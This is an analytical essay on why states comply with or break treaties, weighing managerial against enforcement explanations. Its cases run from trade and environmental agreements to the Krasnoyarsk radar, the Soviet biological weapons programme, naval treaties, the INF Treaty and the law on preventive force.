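Breaches of GATT also fit the three managerial causes badly. Few governments, even among those responsible, attributed European subsidies for pasta and wheat flour to confusion about the rules. Politicians were responding to domestic producers who could reward them for protection. Downs and colleagues suggest that governments set GATT's penalties low on purpose, because each knew it might one day want to break the rules. This resembles the managerial model's acceptable level of compliance, except that the governments are tolerating calculated breaches rather than honest failures. Their example from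 arms control is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which several navies violated deliberately.

They concede, however, that rounds of negotiation did far more than GATT's judicial panels to prevent trade disputes from recurring. They also think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their case for penalties is partly practical, because governments know how to threaten a penalty but have little idea how to change prices or beliefs deliberately.

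Compliance with the rule requiring separate ballast tanks on oil tankers was nearly perfect, but it is hard to credit transparency alone. The rule made violations easy to see, and it also let port authorities detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000.

### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs and two colleagues later examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement separately for depth and enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

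The depth score recorded how far behaviour had changed since signature, so a treaty could score as deep merely because a new technology or a recession had reduced pollution. Even a perfect measure of depth would show only that governments attach penalties to their more ambitious agreements, and Downs acknowledges that governments might be wrong to think penalties useful. A clean test would compare deep agreements that have penalties with otherwise identical ones that do not, but governments have made too few deep agreements without penalties to allow it. Downs instead points to individual cases, such as a long series of ambitious but weakly enforced fishing agreements that members often broke.

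*Non-Compliance Mechanisms or International Courts* (Voigt and Foster, 2024) reports that many treaties have acquired their own non-compliance mechanisms in recent years. The ozone treaty's Implementation Committee is one example. Governments evidently think managerial procedures are worth having too, so their choices, if they count as evidence, do not all favour penalties.

Some writers close to the managerial school reply that a shallow treaty can deepen once its members have learned to trust one another and have seen the evidence, as the ozone agreements did. Downs tested this idea by comparing two groups of environmental agreements. Fourteen began with wide membership, soft obligations, near-unanimous voting and no coercion. The other seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later.

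The typical agreement in the soft group had achieved significantly less, and nearly a third of that group appeared to have achieved nothing. Strong enforcement did not keep other states away, since the seven strict agreements expanded their membership by an average of 308 per cent. But seven is a small sample, and the comparison has its own selection problem, because governments may have chosen the strict design for problems that were easier to solve.

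### The three causes and European air pollution

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 allows a more direct test of the managerial diagnosis. It set national ceilings for 2010 on emissions of four air pollutants, namely sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds. Because the ceilings are numerical, deciding whether a country complied requires no judgement. Every party met its sulphur ceiling, but several exceeded their ceilings for nitrogen oxides, Germany by 23.4 per cent.

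Unclear terms, delay and weak capacity explain little of this. The text was clear, and the parties never disputed its meaning. They had about a decade to prepare, and unexpected social or economic developments account for only a small part of the excess. Countries with greater administrative capacity did no better than the rest.

Across a larger set of 176 national targets under five European air-pollution protocols, greater capacity was associated with worse compliance, even after adjusting for how ambitious each target was. One extra point on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, roughly the gap between Portugal and Finland, was associated with a result almost 11 percentage points worse relative to the target.

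Norway's experience suggests that capacity does not ensure compliance, because a government may use it to pursue goals it values more. Experts repeatedly warned the Norwegian government that it would miss the ceiling for nitrogen oxides, and a 1999 estimate put the cost of compliance at only 200 to 300 million kroner a year. Norway had officials who could work out how to cut emissions, but ministers gave priority to expanding oil and gas production, which releases the same gases, and other able officials were helping them do so.

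These results leave the managerial claim about poor countries largely untested, because most of the parties have middling or high capacity by world standards. The statistics also don't measure whether governments intended to comply. Norway's later conduct fits poorly with the enforcement model too. In 2007 it introduced a tax on nitrogen oxides that cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, although it faced no international penalty for failing to do so.

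A comparison of two overlapping agreements gives more support to enforcement. The UN's Sofia Protocol of 1988 required its parties to hold nitrogen oxide emissions at their 1987 level by 1994, but it lacked strong means of enforcement. Some of these countries were also subject to a European Union directive, which the EU could enforce. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions among countries under a rule with the change among countries outside it. The directive reduced emissions more than the protocol did, and the protocol's apparent effect came from the directive. The article proposes the EU's enforcement powers as the likely reason. But the EU also gives its members help and guidance, so the result supports combining methods at least as much as it supports penalties alone.

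### Management and enforcement in the European Union

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argues, mainly from the case of the EU, that management and enforcement work best together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, begins with managerial measures. It provides money for adjustment, gives new members extra time and issues guidance on unclear rules. When it suspects a breach, it holds informal talks, which resolve cases caused by misunderstanding. If the talks fail, it sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" setting out its legal case, and finally takes the government to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993 the Court has been able to fine a government that ignores its judgment.

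Most disputes ended well before the European Court of Justice imposed a fine. The European Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states between 1978 and 2000. About 38 per cent of the cases reached a reasoned opinion, and 11 per cent went to the Court. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, at rates between 6,000 and 264,000 euros a day. The Court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

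Supporters of either model can cite part of this record. Governments usually settled after discussion, as the managerial model predicts, but they did so knowing that the Commission won about 90 per cent of the cases the Court decided. However, the Court could not impose fines for most of the period, so fines cannot explain the earlier settlements.

The EU's institutions also make it a poor guide to most other treaties. An independent commission brings cases against member states, and an independent court decides them. Member states can sue one another but hardly ever do, because suing is expensive and diplomatically awkward and risks retaliation. Tallberg thinks the EU therefore secures compliance better than treaties that leave governments to police one another.

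Even so, *Policy Matters But How?* (2011) observes that no combination of monitoring, management and enforcement can prevent violations completely. States with weak administrations break EU law more often than those with efficient ones, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Powerful states also break it more often than weaker ones, which looks more like calculation. *Law and Order in the European Union*, an analysis of violations from 1978 to 2002, found that neither model could explain why some members had worse records than others. Its explanation includes a government's freedom from its own parliament, which neither model considers.

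### Koh's criticism

Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, also thought the answer lay inside the state. In his essay *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), partly a review of *The New Sovereignty*, he agreed with Chayes and Chayes that repeated argument moves governments more than sanctions do, but he thought they had not explained why argument works. They described discussions between governments but said too little about how a rule becomes part of a country's own decision-making.

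Koh's explanation has three stages: interaction, interpretation and internalisation. A government, company or campaigning group draws a state into a dispute about a rule. A court, legislature or international body then has to decide what the rule means. Finally, the state absorbs that interpretation into its laws and official procedures. Officials who want to break the rule then have to overcome their own lawyers, legislators and judges as well as foreign governments.

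His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a looser reading of the treaty that would have allowed wider testing of space-based missile defences. Senators, former negotiators and outside lawyers resisted, Congress restricted funding for such tests, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993. Part of the pressure came from Soviet objections, but much of the argument took place in Washington.

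The EU has taken internalisation further than any other treaty system. In the early 1960s its Court ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that this law overrode conflicting national law. Citizens and companies can therefore sue their own governments for a breach, and a 1991 judgment allowed them to claim compensation for their losses. This compensation is a penalty as well as a domestic remedy. Tallberg points out that governments find it very hard to disregard their own courts, but he also says that the effect of these cases is extremely difficult to measure.

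Outside the EU, some of the evidence for domestic pressure comes from surveys. Simmons describes experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. She warns that survey opinions do not easily turn into electoral pressure. She also discusses a theory by the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, in which treaty bodies help voters by revealing what their government has done. That works only if many voters favour compliance and receive the information while they can still act on it.

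## What happens when a government breaks an arms treaty on purpose?

Voters, courts and foreign governments can react to a breach only if they learn of it. Arms control negotiators have therefore put much of their effort into detecting breaches with satellites and on-site inspectors. In *After Detection*, Iklé (1961) asked what would happen after one side caught the other cheating.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains from a violation. He examined four kinds of consequence. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically. The injured country may also take military steps to restore the position it would have been in without the agreement, or go further.

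Chayes and Chayes had an answer, which Downs and colleagues quote. They argued that a high probability of discovery "reduces the expected benefits rather than increasing the costs" and so deters a deliberate violator "regardless of the prospect of sanctions". Let *p* be the probability of discovery, *S* the gain from a breach that stays secret, and *K* the gain from one that the other side discovers. Leaving penalties aside, the expected gain is

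(1 − *p*) × *S* + *p* × *K*

Suppose a hidden missile force is worth 100 to a government if it stays secret and 10 if a rival discovers it in time to prepare. Its expected value is 91 if the chance of discovery is 10%, and 19 if the chance is 90%. If the force costs 30 to build, the government builds it in the first case but not in the second, even though nobody has threatened punishment.

The argument works only if discovery spoils the gain. If a weapon or installation is nearly as useful in the open as in secret, *K* is close to *S* and the probability of discovery hardly matters. Discovery also tends to spoil the gain because the other side responds, for example by building its own weapons, which is the third of Iklé's consequences. Downs and colleagues, citing his article, conclude that transparency matters because of the reaction it provokes, and they count that reaction as enforcement.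 A defender of the managerial model could reply that a country protecting itself is not punishing anyone, because it removes the cheat's advantage without imposing a further loss. But Antonia Handler Chayes (2006) herself later named both deterrence and reassurance as functions of verification.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is the best-known example of the managerial model working in a case of deliberate breach. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, and Chayes and Chayes thought the radar was the only alleged violation that a detached observer could not reasonably dispute.

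The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each side build radars to warn of a missile attack but restricted where they could be built. Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* (1988) that Article VI(b) required each side to place new early-warning radars "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A large radar deep inside a country might also help direct interceptors at incoming warheads. Such radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so the rule gave each side years of notice if the other was preparing to defend its whole territory.

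The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar to close a gap in its warning coverage. The radar stood about seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed north-east across Siberia. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), published on Arms Control Wonk, explains the choice of site using the account of two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and nothing to support construction. After much internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper. Soviet officials later said that the radar tracked objects in space, a claim Krepon calls "not entirely false".

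Two of the three managerial causes, limited capacity and ambiguous treaty language, are partly relevant here. Building in the Arctic was hard, but the Soviet Union could build a radar thirty storeys high, so it did not lack capacity in the Chayeses' sense. It wanted to save money. The treaty was also vague on one point. Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, reported that the 1972 negotiators had never agreed how to distinguish a space-tracking radar from a missile-defence radar, and that this omission had provided the cover story. The Soviet Union may have tested American reactions beforehand. It had placed some earlier radars as much as four hundred kilometres from the border, and some observers thought that Washington's silence about them encouraged the decision to build further inland.

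An American surveillance satellite photographed the radar on a routine sweep, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), so no inspectors were needed to find it. Moscow must have expected this. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) point out in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that when the two sides signed the treaty, an illegal radar of this kind seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it. They conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet Union, which assumed that the American response would be tolerable. The radar could also still give warning of an attack after the United States had found it. The case is a clear counterexample to the claim that likely discovery is enough to deter a violation.

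### Six years of argument

From 1983, the United States pressed its complaint in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had created for such disputes, and through other diplomatic channels. The Soviet side kept telling the Americans that the radar was for space tracking, but some Soviet officials did not believe it. In an internal note, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on defence, acknowledged that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced the interior.

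American officials also knew more than they said. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a secret CIA report of June 1986 that correctly identified the radar's purpose and the reasons for its location, which were cost and access to transport. In public, the Reagan administration continued to warn that the radar and other activities might be preparations for a prohibited nationwide defence. The CIA did not declassify the report until 2000.

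In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to show the site to American members of Congress, scientists and journalists. They took more than a thousand photographs, and nobody interfered. The following month Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept nothing less than dismantling.

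Moscow then sought something in return for the concession. In November 1987, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues listed what the leadership might ask for in a memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They regarded a new American radar in Greenland and another under construction in Britain, both outside US territory, as breaches of the same article. Washington called them modernised versions of older radars. The memorandum proposed that each side stop work on its disputed radars. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

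The Soviet Union asked for less over the next two years. In July 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov publicly offered to dismantle the radar in return for nine or ten more years of the treaty. He did not mention Greenland or Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, and still denied any violation. At a review of the treaty in Geneva that August, he hinted that a joint statement might be enough, but then said he had no authority to make the offer.

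After the review failed, the United States issued the *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), which made two threats. While the radar stood, the United States would find it "impossible to conclude" new agreements on strategic arms or on defence and space. It would also have to consider declaring a material breach, the legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end a treaty. The statement noted that construction had slowed but said that even a complete halt would not be enough.

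A week later a Soviet negotiator, Yuri Roslyakov, spoke frankly over lunch with the American diplomat Edward Ifft. Roslyakov had already called the radar a "stupid mistake". He now said that the people responsible were dead and that Moscow would accept no solution that humiliated Gorbachev. Ifft replied that Washington could not appear to reward Moscow for correcting its own violation. In his report he recommended giving Gorbachev a "small fig leaf", consisting of a mild joint statement about the treaty and talks on how to distinguish the types of radar. He also noted that some members of the American delegation had been gleeful when the review failed.

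By late September the two governments were discussing demolition. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet side wanted to turn the radar site into an international space research centre and destroy only the transmitter's antenna. The Americans insisted on removing both the transmitter and the receiver, along with the structures housing them, because leaving either would make the radar quicker to rebuild. They would let the power plant and offices stay. The ministers could not agree on wording. In October Moscow handed the radar to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and an ambassador told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'".

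A year later, in September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. At a meeting in Wyoming that month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, James Baker, that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen its location for convenience and cost. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, which he said was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum on what to ask for in exchange. Demolition began in May 1990.

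### Persuasion, penalty or a new government?

Chayes and Chayes present the Krasnoyarsk radar as a case in which persistent questioning, or jawboning, worked as intended. The ABM Treaty stayed in force while the two governments argued, and Moscow eventually ran out of excuses and corrected the breach.

According to the same account, the United States tied the radar to progress on future arms agreements. Downs and colleagues count this kind of linkage as enforcement, and the penalty was probably heavy, because Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. American and Soviet officials told reporters in 1990 that Moscow was dismantling the radar to clear the way for that treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

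The Soviet documents fit the rival reading better than the Chayeses' own. An official had conceded in writing by December 1986 that the radar broke the treaty, so nearly three more years of discussion cannot have been needed to clarify the rule. During those years Moscow went from demanding reciprocal limits on American radars to asking for nothing in return, while Washington refused to make concessions. That looks more like bargaining than like two parties solving a shared problem.

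Still, questioning gradually discredited the Soviet cover story, even among Americans who wanted arms control to succeed, which a threat alone could not have done. Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, testified to Congress that the radar was a violation, and Robert McNamara and George Kennan rejected the Soviet explanation in print. If that explanation had remained plausible, critics could have accused the Reagan administration of using the radar as a pretext to avoid a treaty. The managerial model also explains why the details of how the Soviet government backed down mattered so much, since a government that has lied for years needs a way to stop lying.

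Soviet politics had changed as well. Koch and colleagues believe that American resolve outlasted Soviet resolve, but they allow that Moscow might have held out longer without Gorbachev. Gorbachev's concession on the radar was one of several. At the same Wyoming meeting, the Soviet side stopped insisting that cuts in strategic weapons depend on limits to American missile defences, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig examined Soviet records on those defences and found that the American programme had complicated the negotiations and was not decisive in advancing them. He studied a different source of pressure, but his finding is a reason not to assume that Soviet concessions in these years were responses to American demands.

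One successful case cannot show how much each influence contributed. Comparing it with another Soviet breach, which Gorbachev's government handled very differently, helps a little.

### The secret biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, but it was also building the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

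The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They repeated the story for more than a decade, and some Western scientists found it credible. Questioning Soviet officials achieved little because nobody outside the country could check their answers.

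Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the decisive information when he defected to Britain in October 1989, the same week that Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation. The American and British governments complained to Moscow privately in 1990 and obtained visits to several laboratories in early 1991, but Soviet officials continued to deny that the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The three governments agreed on further visits, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had stopped.

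Gorbachev's government gave up the radar while continuing to conceal a far more dangerous violation. The same leadership was in power in both cases, so the arrival of more cooperative leaders cannot fully explain Krasnoyarsk. The radar was visible from space, and Washington had publicly made its removal a condition for a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. The laboratories were easy to disguise, and the two Western governments complained privately, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev at home.

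Carnegie and Carson find that states often have information about other countries' violations but withhold it for fear of exposing how they obtained it. They argue that international organisations can help by receiving such evidence in confidence and acting on it. This complicates the managerial model's emphasis on transparency, because a government may share what it knows only if the recipient promises not to publish it.

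The Soviet biological programme fits one half of the managerial argument about discovery. The chance of detection was low, the programme was worth more in secret than in the open, and the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale. Better inspection might have made cheating less attractive, but biological work is hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines. Koch and colleagues, who are otherwise strict about verification, cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that states will inevitably violate but may still be worth having for the norm it sets.

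### Warships between the wars

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited the number and size of their warships. Governments told one another the displacement of each new ship, but the treaty gave nobody the right to check the figures. Downs and colleagues regard the treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems.

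Several of the listed violations are hard to explain as accidents. The treaty let navies convert unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent. Unclear language did contribute to one dispute, over Japan's promise not to fortify certain Pacific islands, because the treaty did not define a fortification or a naval base. But there was no such doubt about a cruiser's weight, and a navy able to build a cruiser had the technical capacity to comply.

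Their most dramatic example, the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, does not belong on the list, because no naval treaty bound Japan when shipbuilders laid the keel in November 1937. The ship was 95 per cent heavier than announced and carried eighteen-inch guns where the Washington treaty had allowed sixteen. But Japan gave formal notice in December 1934 that it would leave that treaty, and its obligations ended two years later. It also walked out of the talks on a successor agreement in January 1936. The false figures deceived other navies about a ship that Japan was free to build. Design work began while the treaty was in force, but the treaty did not restrict design.

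Removing *Yamato* weakens the illustration more than the argument, because *Atago* and *Gorizia* entered service while the limits applied. Its removal also exposes a gap in any theory of compliance. Japan stopped being a violator when it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, so a count of breaches would show an improvement even though Japan had become a greater danger to the other navies.

The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations during this period and that domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about or suspected. Hardly anyone questioned Japan, so nobody can say whether more questioning would have restrained it.

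Germany's evasion of the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles shows more clearly what happens when the accusers lose interest. According to Koch and colleagues, fear of detection had some effect on German governments in the 1920s, and they offered partial compliance when caught. The threat of military occupation worked best in the short term but may have deepened German resentment of the treaty. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty. Koch and colleagues believe that an imbalance in stakes and resolve may matter most in such cases. Germany cared more about rearming than its former enemies cared about stopping it, whereas over Krasnoyarsk the United States was at least as determined as the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only cases in which a violation had occurred, so their study cannot show how often fear of detection prevents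 one.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections continued for ten years after the deadline for destroying these missiles and ended in 2001. Relations were good at the time, and ten years had seemed long enough.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which it later identified by its Russian designation, 9M729. The treaty allowed countries to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a long-range missile it could fire from a vehicle.

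The two governments discussed the missile for about six years, including in the commission the treaty had created to resolve such questions. At first Russia denied that a missile matching the accusation existed. After Washington named it, Russian officials acknowledged the missile but said its range was within the permitted limit. They called the dispute technical and made accusations of their own, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The Soviet Union had likewise answered accusations about its Krasnoyarsk radar with a cover story about the radar's purpose and a countercharge about American installations abroad. For several years Washington disclosed little of its evidence, which made it easier for Russia to keep up its denials.

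Neither consultation nor pressure got Russia to give up the missile. In late 2017 the United States restricted trade with two Russian companies involved with the missile and began research on its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not test one. Russia kept deploying its missile. In February 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August.

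In Arms Control Wonk, Krepon offers what he calls speculation about why the Soviet government yielded over the radar but the Russian government did not yield over the missile. Soviet generals had resented the INF Treaty from the start because they thought Gorbachev had conceded too much, particularly by giving up missiles in Asia. Krepon guesses that their Russian successors wanted those weapons back and that President Vladimir Putin agreed. On this view, American withdrawal suited Moscow, which could keep the missile and share the blame for the treaty's collapse.

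The INF case counts against simple versions of both models. Years of questioning identified the weapon and discredited much of the Russian defence, yet Russia kept the missile. The penalties were small compared with the value Moscow apparently placed on it, and by then Russia was already under Western sanctions for seizing Crimea in 2014. The United States had little left to withhold that Russia wanted as much as Gorbachev had wanted a treaty on strategic arms, which weakens the argument, always open to advocates of enforcement, that a larger penalty would have worked.

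### Conduct that a government can still reverse

All these violations lasted for years, which gave other governments time to respond. A radar, a stock of anthrax or a force of missiles breaks a treaty for as long as it exists. Diplomats can ask about it repeatedly, dispute the answers, offer something for its removal or refuse to sign the next agreement until it is gone. Governments have also used this time to send inspectors into Iraq and Iran.

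The violator can also return to compliance late. Russia could have destroyed its cruise missiles in 2018, as the Soviet Union had destroyed an earlier generation, and the INF Treaty would probably have survived. A navy could scrap a cruiser that exceeded a treaty's size limit. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk openly breached the ABM Treaty for nearly seven years after an American satellite photographed it, but dismantling it still gave the United States what the treaty had promised.

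## Can unclear rules, weak capacity or delay explain a decision to attack?

An air strike can be over within hours, so other governments cannot spend six years persuading the attacker to stop, as the United States did with the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The managerial model might still explain why the attack happened. Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to weak capacity, time lag or unclear terms, but a government's decision to strike another state is a hard case for all three explanations.

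### Capacity and time lag

Weak capacity explains almost nothing about a decision to attack. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires states to refrain from using force, which any state can do, just as any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere (Chayes and Chayes's example). A government needs no inspectors, engineers or foreign aid to comply, but it does need capacity to break the rule. In *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation*, an article on the law governing resort to war, Joyner (2008) notes that only relatively powerful states would consider attacking another country's weapons programme. Few others can send forces abroad and be confident of withstanding the response.

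Capacity matters more when the law requires a state to act. A weak government may be unable to stop an armed group from crossing its border, and lawyers disagree about whether a state uses force indirectly when it lets others fight from its territory. In such a case, though, the government has failed to prevent an attack rather than decided to launch one.

Time lag doesn't help explain a decision to attack either. Converting a chemical plant takes years, but a state doesn't have to build anything before it can refrain from attacking. According to Joyner, many policymakers think the Charter's rules are out of date because governments wrote them before nuclear weapons had spread. Chayes and Chayes expect deliberate violations to be most likely when circumstances have changed in this way. But a government that makes this argument wants the rule changed rather than more time to comply with it.

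### What counts as an armed attack?

Unclear language is a better explanation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long argued over whether a state may act before the attack begins. The American delegation that helped draft the Charter took the narrow reading, that it may not. One of its members, Harold Stassen, explained that the delegation had deliberately left out a right to act earlier (Hurd, 2016, *The permissive power of the ban on war*).

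The wider reading relies on the word "inherent", which Article 51 uses to describe the right of self-defence. If the right existed before the Charter, the Charter may have left it unchanged. Schachter (1984), in *The Right of States to Use Armed Force*, considers this plausible because the drafters wrote the article to protect an inter-American defence treaty that dealt with armed attacks, and may not have meant the phrase "armed attack" as a limit. In 1946 the United States proposed that "armed attack" should cover certain preparations for dropping a bomb as well as the bombing itself.

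Lawyers who accept the wider right usually require the attack to be imminent, which is the modern form of a nineteenth-century test. In 1837 British soldiers crossed the Niagara River, set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, and sent it over the falls. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

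Supporters of the wider right of self-defence argue that no country should have to wait for a nuclear missile that could destroy its ability to respond. Opponents, including Louis Henkin, answer that a government facing an imminent attack will defend itself whatever the law says, and that a looser rule would make it easier to attack on a pretext. Schachter takes a middle position. He would allow defence against an attack that is clearly about to begin, because he does not think the law should forbid what a country must do to survive, but not against more distant threats.

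A preventive strike on a weapons programme is unlawful on either reading. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It called this pre-emption, but a state that does not know when or where an attack will come can hardly show that one is imminent. Webster's wording requires that there be no moment for deliberation, which almost by definition excludes an air raid that a cabinet has debated for months. Joyner concludes that a state violates Article 2(4) if it attacks another merely for developing or possessing weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 a panel reporting to the UN Secretary-General saw no need to rewrite Article 51. It said that a government with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council.

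### Honest doubt and convenient doubt

A vague rule excuses a breach only if the government was really in doubt. In April 1980 the United States sent forces to rescue the embassy staff whom Iran was holding hostage in Tehran. Many jurists accept that a state may rescue its citizens abroad if they are in imminent danger and the local government will not protect them. The hostages had faced public threats of execution, but a case about their release was still before the International Court of Justice. Schachter thinks that nobody can say, even with hindsight, how great the danger was, and he would not call the attempt illegal. But he rejects Britain's claim that it was protecting its citizens when it intervened in Egypt in 1956. The doubt in the Iranian case was mostly about facts, such as what the hostage-takers would do, and clearer wording in the Charter could not have resolved it.

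One sign that a government is using vagueness as cover is that it would not accept its own argument from a rival. Chayes and Chayes give an example from missile defence. In the 1980s the Pentagon set up a legal unit to check that tests of space-based weapons complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and relied on design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Preventive force raised a similar problem in 2003, when India's foreign minister said that his country had a much better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq. Governments that accepted the American argument would presumably not have welcomed an Indian attack on nuclear-armed Pakistan.

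Christine Gray, an international lawyer whom Joyner quotes, found that states rarely claim a right to strike first. They prefer to stretch the meaning of "armed attack" so they can say the other side attacked first. Gray thinks they do this because they know most other states would reject such a right. A government that chooses its argument for this reason understands the rule fairly well.

The managerial model's remedy for honest doubt about a rule is better dispute settlement, which has occasionally worked for the law on force. Article 2(4) forbids force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and some governments have argued that this leaves them free to use force merely to secure a legal right. After mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. In the Corfu Channel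 case of 1949, the International Court rejected Britain's defence, reasoning that a right to intervene in this way would in practice belong to the most powerful states. The judgment clarified the rule, but only after the operation, and most disputes about force never reach the Court because it needs both sides' consent.

### Does the law restrain force or license it?

Ian Hurd, an American political scientist, thinks that the ban on war mainly gives governments justifications for using force. Before 1945 a ruler might openly go to war over an unpaid debt or a dynastic quarrel. The UN Charter ruled out such reasons but gave legal backing to wars of self-defence, and states have been widening that category ever since. They claim self-defence both before they have been attacked and well afterwards. The United States called its 1986 bombing of Libya self-defence, although it came ten days after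 the Berlin disco bombing that prompted it. Governments have also used self-defence to justify rescuing citizens abroad and killing members of armed groups in distant countries. The text of Article 51 requires states to stop fighting in self-defence when the Security Council acts, but those fighting in Kuwait and Afghanistan continued, and the Council endorsed their decision.

Hurd concludes that the law has become "infrangible", meaning that nobody can break it. If a state may use force whenever its security requires, any war it fights for its security is lawful. Powerful states benefit most because their conduct most influences how others interpret the rules. This conclusion is especially damaging to the managerial model because jawboning works by exhausting a government's excuses, and on Hurd's account a competent foreign ministry can always find a new one.

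Schachter had already answered the similar charge that the Charter can justify almost any use of force. He argues that Article 2(4) has a "reasonably clear core meaning", as shown by how often other states reject an attacker's arguments. When India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, it claimed it could not be violating a border because Goa was legally Indian. Argentina argued much the same about the Falkland Islands in 1982. Many states sympathised with these territorial claims, but a substantial number still deplored the use of force. The Bengalis whom Indian troops intervened to protect in 1971 also drew sympathy, but the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a withdrawal. An overwhelming majority condemned the American invasion of Grenada in 1983.

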